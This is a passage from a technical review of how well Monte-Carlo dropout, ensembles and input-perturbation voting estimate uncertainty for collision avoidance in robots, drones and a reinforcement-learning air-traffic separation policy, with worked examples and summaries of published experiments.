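All the plausible weights give similar predictions near the training data, but their predictions can differ a lot far from it. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so the usual approach replaces the *posterior* $p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})$ with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ that is as close to it as possible.

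Gal and Ghahramani chose the distribution that dropout itself produces. It takes a fixed weight matrix $M$ and sets random columns to zero:

$$W = M\,\operatorname{diag}(z), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, splits into three terms:

$$D_{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\big) = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \omega)\right] + D_{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big) + \log p(\mathcal{D}).$$

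The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so minimising the divergence means minimising the other two. The first is the average error of the masked networks on the training data. Dropout training gets an unbiased estimate of this error by drawing one random mask per example. The second penalises $q$ for differing from the *prior* $p(\omega)$, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, this is approximately a penalty on large weights, which ordinary training often includes.

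So a network trained with dropout and a suitable weight penalty has already gone through a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Averaging over masks then approximates the integral:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p(y \mid x, \omega_t), \qquad \omega_t \sim q(\omega).$$

This works only if the network was trained with dropout, because dropout training fits the masked versions of $M$ to the data. Without dropout, training fits only the complete network. Suppose such a network computes an output of 1 as the difference between two units, 10 − 9. Ignoring rescaling, switching off one unit gives −9 and switching off the other gives 10. The spread is large even if this input appeared a thousand times in training. It reflects how sensitive the network is to losing units, and is little evidence of which weights the data support. For DODA, the Bayesian reading therefore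 holds only if the underlying policy was also trained with dropout.

The derivation also fits reinforcement learning poorly. It assumes a fixed set of inputs with known right answers, but PPO trains on flights that change with the policy and aren't labelled with right answers, so the theory applies to a separation policy more by analogy than by proof.

### Undecided passes and contradictory passes

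A policy's output is already a set of probabilities, so a single pass can be undecided by itself. To separate this from disagreement between passes, one can use *entropy*,

$$H(\mathbf{p}) = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$. With three actions, entropy runs from 0, when one action has all the probability, to $\ln 3 = 1.099$ nats, when all three are equally likely. If $\bar{\mathbf{p}}$ is the average over $n$ passes, its entropy has two parts:

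$$H(\bar{\mathbf{p}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H(\mathbf{p}_t) + I.$$

The first part is the average entropy of a single pass. The remainder $I$, called *mutual information*, measures how much the probabilities differ between passes and is zero when they are all the same. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) uses a split of this kind to separate randomness in the environment from uncertainty about the weights when making decisions.

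For a policy that can slow down, hold speed or speed up, the split looks like this (in nats):

| Probabilities in the passes (slow, hold, speed up) | Total entropy | Average per pass | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half (0.9, 0.1, 0), half (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Half (1, 0, 0), half (0, 1, 0) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| All (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

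The first three rows have the same average, 50% slowing down and 50% holding, so a module that uses only the average can't distinguish them, even though they call for different responses. The first row might describe a crossing where both actions work equally well, and more training would change nothing. In the third row, each pass is certain, but half choose slowing down and half choose holding, which suggests that the training data did not establish which action is better.

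The fourth row is the dangerous one in a new sector. If holding speed is wrong there, nothing in the outputs gives it away.

### When the spread does grow

Dropout works as intended in some of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory and had them predict values well beyond the last measurement. The network gave a confident and absurd value when dropout was turned off during prediction. Leaving it on still produced a wrong average, but with a large spread.

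The spread of predictions kept growing away from the training data with ReLU units, whose output can rise without limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off. A detector that assumes a steadily growing spread could therefore work with one network and fail with another that fits the training data equally well.

They also trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on 12 pictures of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the two pictures classified as 5, the spread was extremely large, even though a single pass could give 5 a high probability.

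### A spread that ignores the amount of data

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the dropout spread need not shrink as data accumulate. They prove that training with a fixed dropout rate leads to the same spread whether each example in a data set appears once, twice or a thousand times. A proper posterior would become much narrower if the repeats were new observations. They call the result "somewhat contrived", but it follows directly from a dropout rate that doesn't depend on the data.

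Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, make the problem concrete with a network that simply adds up $K$ weights, each of which dropout removes with probability $p$. Trained to predict numbers whose average is $\bar{y}$, its outputs should have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\bar{y}\sqrt{K p (1-p)}}{K(1-p) + p}.$$

This formula includes neither the number of training examples nor their scatter. Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 weights and 3,200 random numbers centred on 10. The table's third column gives the ordinary statistical uncertainty about an average of 3,200 numbers, and the fourth gives the square root of the variance they measured.

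| Dropout rate | Scatter of the data | Real uncertainty about the average | Dropout spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The real uncertainty grows tenfold with the scatter, but the dropout spread barely changes. Changing the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses, roughly doubles the spread. The formula also makes the spread proportional to the predicted value, so the same network would look twice as uncertain when predicting 20 as when predicting 10.

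This matters for exploration, where a learning program uses its uncertainty to decide what to try next. Suppose it can choose between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. With a fixed dropout rate, the mask always has some chance of removing the units behind the better machine's estimate, so the program keeps choosing the worse machine at a steady rate, however long it plays. Gal and Ghahramani saw a similar problem. When dropout guided their simulated agent's exploration, it learned quickly, reaching an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for a standard method. But it stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still making random moves.

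The objection matters less for recognising unfamiliar traffic, because a detector only needs uncertainty to be higher in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, even if the amounts themselves are wrong. An engineer could record the spread on ordinary flights in the training sector and raise an alarm whenever the spread in a new state exceeds, say, 99% of those values. This would cancel out the dropout rate's effect on the overall scale, but it would not help if the spread failed to rise in unfamiliar states.

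### Agreement far from the training data

The spread can fail to rise because all the masked networks share one set of weights. In the invented policy from the previous section, the score for holding speed kept rising in a longer sector while the score for slowing down stayed at 0. If 256 units contribute equally to the holding score and the dropout rate is 0.2, then by Verdoja and Kyrki's reasoning its standard deviation is about 3% of its value.

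| | Training sector | Longer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Score for holding | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Probability of holding in about 95% of passes | 87% to 89% | 96% to 98% |

The scores spread out more in the longer sector, but the softmax compresses high scores, so the probabilities are closer together than in training. A detector based on disagreement between passes would therefore rate the unfamiliar sector as safer. Real networks have unequal weights and several layers, which usually makes the spread larger, but it is not necessarily largest where the policy is wrong.

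The spread between passes can even fall to zero. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small non-linear network on noisy data whose average was 0.5 for every input. Its last layer had a bias term, a constant that dropout doesn't affect. Training set the weights to zero and left the bias to produce the answer, so every pass gave the same output. Training could push a separation policy towards the same solution if one action is nearly always right in its training sector, as holding speed was for D2MAV-A in sector A.

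### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed dropout rate is a weakness. With the rate fixed, training can reduce the spread of the predictions only by shrinking the weights, which soon hurts the fit. One remedy is to try several rates for each layer and keep the combination that predicts held-out data best, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of layers. In reinforcement learning, the search would have to start again whenever new data arrived.

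Their method learns a separate rate for each layer along with the weights. For $N$ training examples, each layer with $K$ input units adds a penalty to the training objective that is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\ell^2(1-p)}{2}\,\|M\|^2 - K\,H(p)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is a constant set by the prior and $H(p)$ is the entropy of a single on/off choice. That entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the second term pulls the rate up towards one half. The need to fit the data pulls it down. Because of the factor $1/N$, the penalty counts for less as data accumulate, and the rate can fall.

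Gradient methods need a smooth function of $p$, which an on/off mask doesn't provide. Gal and colleagues therefore replace it with

$$\tilde{z} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ is a small constant and $\tilde{z}$ is the degree to which a unit is switched off. With $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.7$ gives 0.005 and $u = 0.9$ gives 0.9997. About a fifth of the draws end up near 1, as they should, but small changes in $p$ now have a smooth effect.

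On simulated data from a straight line with added noise, the learned dropout rates started near 0.5 with 10 examples and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The estimated model uncertainty also fell, while the estimated noise approached its true value. Gal and colleagues also report that a reinforcement-learning agent's uncertainty fell as it gathered data. These results answer the objection about duplicated data at least to the extent that uncertainty changes in the right direction. But each layer still uses one dropout rate for all inputs, so any difference in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar states must come from the weights.

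Osband and colleagues reply that learning the rate gives no guarantee of how close the result comes to the true posterior. They also see a deeper problem in the way reinforcement learning estimates future reward. Many methods train the value of one state to match the estimated value of the next. Suppose the next state's value $Y$ is uncertain, with mean $\mu_Y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Y$. If training treats the current state's value $X$ as independent of $Y$, the expected squared error is

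$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-Y)^2\right] = (\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2,$$

which is smallest when $\sigma_X = 0$. The earlier state ends up looking certain even though everything after it is in doubt. In an aircraft's value estimates, this could mean high uncertainty at a strange crossing but none five minutes before it, when a small speed change would still be enough.

### Dropout against ensembles

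The usual alternative to dropout is an *ensemble*, a group of networks with different starting weights, often trained on different random samples of the data. Training makes the networks agree where there are data, but their outputs can differ elsewhere. A *bootstrap network* needs less computation because it shares most layers and has several separate output layers, called heads. Osband and colleagues add a fixed random network to each head. Training fits the sum of the two to the data, so the random parts cancel out in familiar states but still affect the output in others.

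*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods in a 12-by-4 grid with a wall down the middle. In training, an agent started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half. The test swapped the two halves. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and estimated the value of each move. The dropout versions made ten passes, and the bootstrap versions had ten heads.

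The bootstrap networks gave higher uncertainty in the mirrored grid than in the familiar one throughout training. With dropout, this order sometimes reversed as training went on, and learning the dropout rate didn't solve the problem. In some runs, uncertainty in the familiar grid even increased with more training.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, turned this into a detection test. It flagged a state as unfamiliar when the state's uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average. It used a similar grid and LunarLander, a game about landing a rocket on a pad, and moved the start, goal or pad progressively further from the training positions. Monte-Carlo dropout used a learned dropout rate and 40 or 80 forward passes. The results are F1 scores, which combine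 the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states detected, and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

| Method | Grid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout with a learned rate | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |
| Bootstrap networks | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |

F1 scores can be roughly converted to detection rates by assuming that there are equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar states, and that 16% of the familiar ones exceed the threshold, as they would on a bell curve. A detector with no information would then detect 16% of unfamiliar states and have an F1 score of about 0.24. Dropout's LunarLander scores would correspond to detecting between 19% and 37% of unfamiliar states, and the best bootstrap score to about 95%. Dropout's worst score in the grid would correspond to about 1%, far worse than chance.

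The mildest changes were hard for any method to detect, because the test labelled states by the environment they came from. In the first altered grid, start and goal each moved by one column out of five, so about 64% of episodes began from positions that also occurred in training. This overlap can't explain dropout's results at larger changes. The bootstrap scores rose as the changes grew, while dropout's showed no clear pattern. Between two of the grid settings, the dropout uncertainty fell sharply even though the agent performed worse.

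Using 80 passes instead of 40 helped only a little, so too few samples was not the main problem. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite an image-classification study by Beluch and colleagues, who also found that ensembles worked better. Beluch and colleagues suggested that masked copies of one network are less varied than separate networks and have less capacity.

These tests used small networks that estimate values, whereas D2MAV-A chooses actions directly, so the scores don't transfer to it. But the tests show that learning the dropout rate, the main reply to the theoretical objections, was not enough even in simple environments. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes DropConnect, a variation on dropout that removes individual connections instead of whole units. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) combines dropout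 with bootstrapping to detect unusual pedestrian behaviour.

Ensembles take more computation because each member has to be trained. Training one D2MAV-A policy takes three to five hours, so training ten would take 30 to 50 hours on the same workstation. That is feasible, but DODA was meant to avoid any new training.

### Disagreement, unfamiliarity and danger

Separately trained networks can also disagree in familiar states. If either of two aircraft could safely give way at a crossing, some networks may learn to slow down there and others to hold speed. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues try to filter out such false alarms. They count how many networks choose each action and compute the variance of the counts, which is high when the networks agree. With ten networks and three actions, counts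 of 10, 0 and 0 have a variance of 22.2, while counts of 5, 5 and 0 have a variance of 5.6.

They then compare the state with its closest familiar counterpart. If the networks also split 5 to 5 there, the difference is zero and the split is probably harmless. If the networks all agree in the familiar state, the difference is 16.7 and the new state should trigger an alarm. A familiar counterpart is easy to identify in the simplified grid worlds where Eilers and colleagues developed the method. In a sector with a dozen aircraft, someone would first have to define which traffic situations count as close.

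Another option is to check whether the input itself looks unfamiliar, without using the policy. In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues did this for a simulated warehouse vehicle with a camera. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct 20,000 images of familiar scenes, and treated poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. The vehicle had learned to avoid blue and dark red obstacles, and the test used green ones of different shapes.

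In about 70 test episodes, uncertainty was rarely high when there was no crash, so there were few false alarms. It was high in some crashes but low in others, which would have gone unnoticed. Roza and colleagues measured uncertainty only in the last state of each episode, when any crash had already happened or was about to. An aircraft that can only change its speed needs the warning several minutes earlier.

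## How have robots used dropout uncertainty to avoid collisions?

Robots can add dropout uncertainty to the estimated risk of a collision, so that a manoeuvre counts as more dangerous when the network's predictions for it vary more between passes. The planner compares several manoeuvres at each step using this combined risk, so it needs no alarm threshold.

Two designs, from 2017 and 2018, use dropout uncertainty differently. One slows the robot down where its predictions are uncertain, and the other steers it away from uncertain directions. Both combine dropout with bootstrapping, so neither isolates the effect of dropout.

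### Slowing down where predictions are uncertain

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles by trial and error has to hit some of them. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted those collisions to happen at low speed. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and returns a score $f$. The logistic function $L(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ turns this score into the probability of a collision within the next second or two. The program evaluates several bootstrap copies of the network with different dropout masks, then combines the mean and standard deviation of the scores:

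$$\tilde{P} = L\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda_{STD}\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\right).$$

The weight $\lambda_{STD}$ sets how much the spread counts. The cost of a movement sequence is then

$$C = C_{task} + \tilde{P}\,\lambda_{COLL}\,v^2,$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed and $C_{task}$ measures how far its velocity is from the target. Because speed is squared, a collision at half speed costs a quarter as much. The planner computes this cost for a fixed set of sequences, carries out the first movement of the cheapest one, and starts again with a new image.

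In an invented example, the target speed is 1.2 m/s, $\lambda_{COLL} = 2$, $\lambda_{STD} = 1$, the mean score is −2, and the risk is the same at every speed. In a familiar corridor, where the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimated risk is 14% and the optimal speed is the full 1.2 m/s. In an unfamiliar corridor, where the standard deviation is 2, the estimated risk is 50% and the optimal speed drops to 0.5 m/s. Without the standard-deviation term, the estimated risk would be 12% in both corridors, and the robot would drive through both at full speed.

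The formula adds the spread before applying the logistic function, and this order affects the estimated risk. Suppose half the passes give a score of −9 and half give −3. As probabilities, these are 0.01% and 4.7%, which look close together. With $\lambda_{STD} = 2$, adding two standard deviations to the average score gives a risk of 50%, while doing the same with the probabilities gives only 7%.

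### Crashes during training

Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a real one and a radio-controlled car:

| | Simulated quadrotor | Real quadrotor | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed (m/s) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Planning horizon (s) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Candidate sequences | 190 | 190 | 49 |
| Bootstrap copies | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Dropout rate | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Runs per experiment | 400 | 100 | 200 |
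| Experiments per setting | 5 | 5 | 2 |

In the simulation, the quadrotor had to fly past a cylinder using a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale image. Without the spread term, it approached its target speed but collided at high speed while learning. Adding the term made its collisions slower, although a large $\lambda_{STD}$ kept it below the target speed.

Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread with a constant to test whether any extra penalty would make the robot safer by slowing it down. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the quadrotor worse at its task without making it safer, and a constant of 100 made it much safer but far too slow. Raising $\lambda_{COLL}$ didn't help either. This is good evidence that the spread carried information about the surroundings. However, they didn't test any constants between 10 and 100, and one of those might have done better than the ones they tried.

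The real quadrotor learned to fly around a single obstacle, starting from six flights by a human pilot, two of which were crashes. The pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the program counted each takeover as a collision. With $\lambda_{STD} = 2$, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions than without the spread term, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target speed and its final performance was worse.

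During training, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with the spread term and reached similar speeds. That is a modest difference for two experiments per setting. By the end of training, the car avoided collisions in almost 70% of its runs with or without the term, so there is no clear sign that the term made the trained car safer. Each vehicle stayed in one environment, so these experiments don't show how a trained system performs in a new one.

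Kahn and colleagues point out that the method depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. The robot may crash at high speed if the estimated uncertainty is too low in a dangerous place. If the estimate is too high everywhere, the robot always stays cautious, which may be what happened to the real quadrotor.

### Steering away from uncertain directions

Lütjens, Everett and How, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended this approach to moving pedestrians. They removed the link between uncertainty and speed because slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway. Their planner instead chooses among 11 headings by minimising

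$$C = \lambda_v \operatorname{Var}(P) + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}(P) + \lambda_g\,t_{goal},$$

where $P$ is the predicted collision probability and $t_{goal}$ is the estimated time to reach the goal. After training, the weights are $\lambda_v = 200$, $\lambda_c = 25$ and $\lambda_g = 2$.

The predictions come from five recurrent networks, each run with 20 dropout masks that switch off about 30% of the units. All 100 passes take 32 milliseconds on a small cloud server. The networks receive the pedestrian's recent positions and velocities, so they can respond to how an encounter develops, which D2MAV-A can't do.

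Suppose the robot can take a direct path to its goal in 5 seconds or a detour in 6 seconds, and the average collision risk is 20% for both. On the direct path, 80 of the 100 passes predict a risk of 5% and the other 20 predict 80%, which gives a variance of 0.09. On the detour, half the passes predict 15% and half 25%, for a variance of 0.0025. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Weight on variance, $\lambda_v$ | Cost of direct path | Cost of detour | Choice |
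|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | Direct path |
| 20 | 16.8 | 17.05 | Direct path |
| 50 | 19.5 | 17.1 | Detour |
| 200 | 33.0 | 17.5 | Detour |

The choice switches from the direct path to the detour at a weight of about 23, where the penalty for the direct path's extra variance equals the detour's extra second. The designer has to decide how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid a given amount of disagreement, because the predictions don't determine this tradeoff.

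When travel times are equal, a weight of 200 on the variance can also make the planner choose a heading that every pass predicts will end in a collision over one that most passes predict is safe. If all passes are certain of a collision, the variance is zero and the collision terms add 25 to the cost. If 20 passes are certain of a collision and the other 80 are certain there will be none, the average risk adds 5 and the variance adds 32, for a total of 37. This only matters when no better heading is available, but the choice matters most in those emergencies. Kahn's formula avoids the problem because its risk estimate can never exceed 1.

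The variance here also comes from probabilities rather than scores, so the logistic function can hide disagreement. In the earlier example with scores of −9 and −3, the variance would add only 0.11 to the cost, about as much as a 0.06-second delay.

### Tests with faulty observations

Lütjens and colleagues trained the system with clean data about one moving obstacle, then degraded the data in four ways. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for position and 0.5 m/s for velocity. They report the variance of the predictions, summed over all headings. The last column gives the equivalent typical standard deviation for one heading, which cannot be much above 0.5.

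| Observations | Summed variance | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.18 |
| Added noise | 0.820 | 0.27 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.35 |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | 0.42 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 0.47 |

The uncertainty rose in all four cases and was close to its maximum when the position was hidden. In that case, about half the passes predicted a collision for most headings.

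Lütjens and colleagues then compared the system with one that had no variance penalty. The two had similar numbers of collisions under training conditions, but the system with the penalty had fewer when noise was added or when velocity or position was hidden. When observations were missing, the penalty did not reduce collisions, although the system with it reached the goal faster. Missing observations had produced the second-highest uncertainty, so detecting high uncertainty did not always help the system avoid collisions.

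The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect during use, because the two systems also trained differently. In the system with the penalty, $\lambda_v$ rose from −50,000 to 200 during training, and a negative weight rewards the robot for trying headings on which the passes disagree. This exploration led to fewer collisions in a separate test where an obstacle stood close in front of the robot. With a constant weight, training settled on a policy that collided in 80% of runs. The system without the penalty had $\lambda_v = 0$ throughout training and had no such incentive to explore, so its predictors may have learned from less varied experience. Running the same trained predictors with and without the penalty would have been a cleaner test.

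All four tests changed the data but not the pedestrian's behaviour. In another test, a robot trained with pedestrians that cooperated in avoiding it met some that didn't, and the uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may not have been new to the networks, since cooperative pedestrians also walk straight ahead when they are far away. They also mention dropout's known overconfidence as a possible cause.

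This is a bad sign for air traffic, because an airliner without a separation policy that flies at its planned speed looks the same as an equipped airliner that has chosen to hold its speed. The difference shows only when the unequipped one fails to give way, and by then there may be too little time for a speed change to work.

### A collision predictor or the policy's own uncertainty?

Both designs measure uncertainty about collisions, not about which action to take. Lütjens and colleagues justify this by arguing that a policy serves several goals at once, so the spread of its outputs might come from uncertainty about the fastest route rather than about safety.

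Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a learned collision probability can be wrong and doesn't reflect how uncertain the policy is about its action. Their simulated robot moves among people using a PPO policy trained with dropout. Each pass through the network with dropout on gives a mean and a variance for the robot's speed and change of heading. The variance of the means across passes measures model uncertainty, and the average of the variances measures randomness in the environment. If half the passes recommend 0.4 m/s and half recommend 1.0 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the model uncertainty is 0.09 and the randomness is 0.01.

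Flögel and colleagues had to change PPO, which normally learns one variance for all states. Making the variance depend on the observation destabilised training, so they capped the variance and added a term that pulls it towards a target value. They also removed dropout from the critic and used a higher dropout rate in operation than in training.

Flögel and colleagues' robot switches from its usual social behaviour to cautious collision avoidance when uncertainty is high. They report fewer collisions in disturbed environments with this switch. They also found that dropout responded more strongly to disturbances than an ensemble did, and that its type of uncertainty better matched the type of disturbance. Sedlmeier and colleagues had found dropout worse than bootstrapping at detecting changed environments, so which method works better seems to depend on the network and the task. A stronger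 response also doesn't improve detection if dropout's uncertainty estimate rises in familiar states too.

Switching between controllers is also risky. Lütjens and colleagues describe a robot whose learned policy would pass a pedestrian on the left while its safety controller would pass on the right. A gradual transition between the two could steer the robot into the pedestrian. An immediate switch avoids this, but may produce a sudden manoeuvre that nearby people don't expect.

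### Drones and vehicles since 2025

The strongest recent field tests used drones in Finnish forests. In *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025) improved ORACLE, a planner described in *Uncertainty-Aware Visually-Attentive Navigation Using Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Like Kahn's planner, it predicts the collision risk of many short manoeuvres, in this case 256 combinations of turning and climbing. An early version of ORACLE used dropout, but the 2025 system averages the predictions of three separately trained networks, each evaluated for several slightly different estimates of the drone's own motion.

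Del Col and colleagues' method doesn't penalise disagreement between its three networks, so predictions of 5%, 5% and 80% count the same as three predictions of 30%. They rely on a separate geometric check to protect against wrong predictions. It removes any direction in which the depth camera detects an obstacle too close. They added it because the networks sometimes proposed unsafe movements, especially in new or very cluttered surroundings. If no safe direction remains, the drone stops and turns on the spot until it finds one.

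Each flight covered 60 metres, and the target speed was 1 m/s except where noted:

| Forest | System | Completed flights |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Original planner | 5 of 15 |
| Difficult | Original planner, retrained for this forest | 8 of 15 |
| Difficult | 2025 system | 15 of 15 |
| Difficult, at 1.3 m/s | 2025 system | 15 of 15 |
| Medium | 2025 system | 15 of 15 |
| Very difficult | 2025 system | 12 of 15 |

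The improvement over the original planner is too large to be luck, though 15 successes in 15 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 18%. The cause of the improvement is much harder to identify, because Del Col and colleagues also added sideways movement, better position estimates, repair of gaps in the depth image, a rule against rapid changes of direction and faster computation, and did not test these changes one at a time.

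They attribute the performance limit in the hardest forest mainly to thin branches that the depth camera didn't detect. The geometric check uses the same depth image as the networks, so it can miss the same branches.

Road-driving research now also uses dropout as a baseline for newer methods. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds dropout to an existing driving planner without retraining it, using a rate of 0.1 and four extra passes. Its own method estimates risk with one pass of a small additional network. *MonoMPC* (2025), which guides a ground robot using a single camera, describes ensembles as requiring heavy computation and lists less demanding ways to capture model uncertainty as future work.

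Some recent systems get good results by using other kinds of uncertainty. The planner in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about other road users' intentions, their future paths and the vehicle's own position. Its collision rate was 0% over 100 simulated trials, compared with 36% for a planner that ignored uncertainty and 10% for one that limited the probability of a collision. It was then tested on small wheeled robots. These results support planning with uncertainty in general, but they are not evidence for dropout.

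### What an airliner would need

Using Kahn's or Lütjens's design on an airliner would require a collision predictor, which D2MAV-A doesn't have. Its critic estimates total future reward, which combines lost separation with the penalty for speed changes and doesn't compare individual actions. A new predictor would have to learn from flights that lost separation, which a trained policy rarely produces. Most examples would therefore come from early training or deliberately bad flying, where the traffic looks different from the traffic under a trained policy.

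The airliner would also need to plan several minutes ahead, whereas Kahn's robots planned at most 2 seconds ahead. With a choice of three actions every 12 seconds, there are more than 14 million possible three-minute plans. A designer could cut these to a handful, for example by considering only plans that hold one of five speeds throughout, but this would rule out any plan that changes speed.

For an airliner, the hardest thing to replace is the option of slowing down for safety. A car or a drone can stop when every prediction is uncertain, but an airliner has to keep flying. A collision would be catastrophic even at the airliner's lowest speed, so a collision penalty that falls with the square of the speed makes no sense. Slowing down can also create a new conflict. If an airliner slows by 40 knots while another follows 5 miles behind at the original speed, the gap shrinks to 3 miles in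 three minutes. D2MAV-A can't use Lütjens's alternative of turning away either.

DODA needs neither a collision predictor nor a planner, but it still has no action that is safe by default.

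## What is gained by perturbing the input and taking a vote?

DODA uses *execution-time augmentation*, also called test-time augmentation: it gives the policy several slightly altered copies of the current state and takes the most common action. The vote can remove mistakes that the policy makes only in small regions of the state space. Where the policy is wrong across a larger region, voting does not help and can make the wrong action more likely.

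### From flipped photographs to aircraft positions

Augmentation began as a way to enlarge small training sets by flipping, cropping, rotating and rescaling photographs. Several groups later found that combining a trained network's predictions for altered copies of a test image also improved accuracy. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018) calls these early uses ad hoc because they lacked a theoretical explanation. That same year, Ayhan and Berens found that altered copies can also help estimate uncertainty in the input, and Guo and colleagues cite this result as the precedent for DODA. The method has since spread beyond images. *Test-time data augmentation* (2024), for example, applies it to a recurrent network that makes predictions about composite materials.

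A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. If the network's prediction changes when the photograph is mirrored, at least one of the two predictions is wrong, and combining them can correct some of these mistakes.

Moving an aircraft is different because it can change the right action. At a 60° crossing with equal speeds, for example, a lead of 4 miles is safe, so both aircraft can hold speed. With a lead of 3 miles, they would come within 2.6 miles of each other, so one has to change speed. A policy that outputs different actions for these two states is working properly.

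The equivalent of mirroring a photograph is mirroring a sector, with every position and heading reflected together. The correct speed changes stay the same, but D2MAV-A receives absolute locations, so a mirrored sector may look unlike anything in its training. Adding separate random noise to each input can make the inputs contradict each other. The state contains both the aircraft's locations and the distances between them, so in an altered copy two aircraft can be 5 miles apart according to their locations but 6 miles apart according to the distance input, which never happens with accurate data.

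Adding noise is better justified when the sensors are inaccurate. If a reported position can be wrong by up to a mile, the altered copies represent places where the aircraft might be. This works only if the added noise resembles the sensor's error. If a faulty sensor reports one aircraft 2 miles too far east, for example, the copies cluster around the wrong position. In a new sector with accurate data, there is no sensor error to represent, so any benefit must have another cause.

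*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that test-time augmentation can turn many correct predictions into incorrect ones, and vice versa. The effect depends on the problem, the amount of training data, the network and the kind of augmentation.

### Five passes and two actions

Suppose only two actions are plausible, and each pass independently chooses the right one with probability $q$. A vote of five is right when at least three passes are:

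$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}q^k(1-q)^{5-k}.$$

For $q = 0.7$, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 83.7%. For $q = 0.4$, the total is 31.7%.

| Right action in one pass | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

Voting makes the most common action more likely to be chosen, whether it is right or wrong, and adding votes increases this effect. With three actions, the most common one doesn't need a majority. If the right action is chosen 40% of the time and the two wrong ones 30% each, a vote of five picks the right one 44.7% of the time, with ties broken at random.

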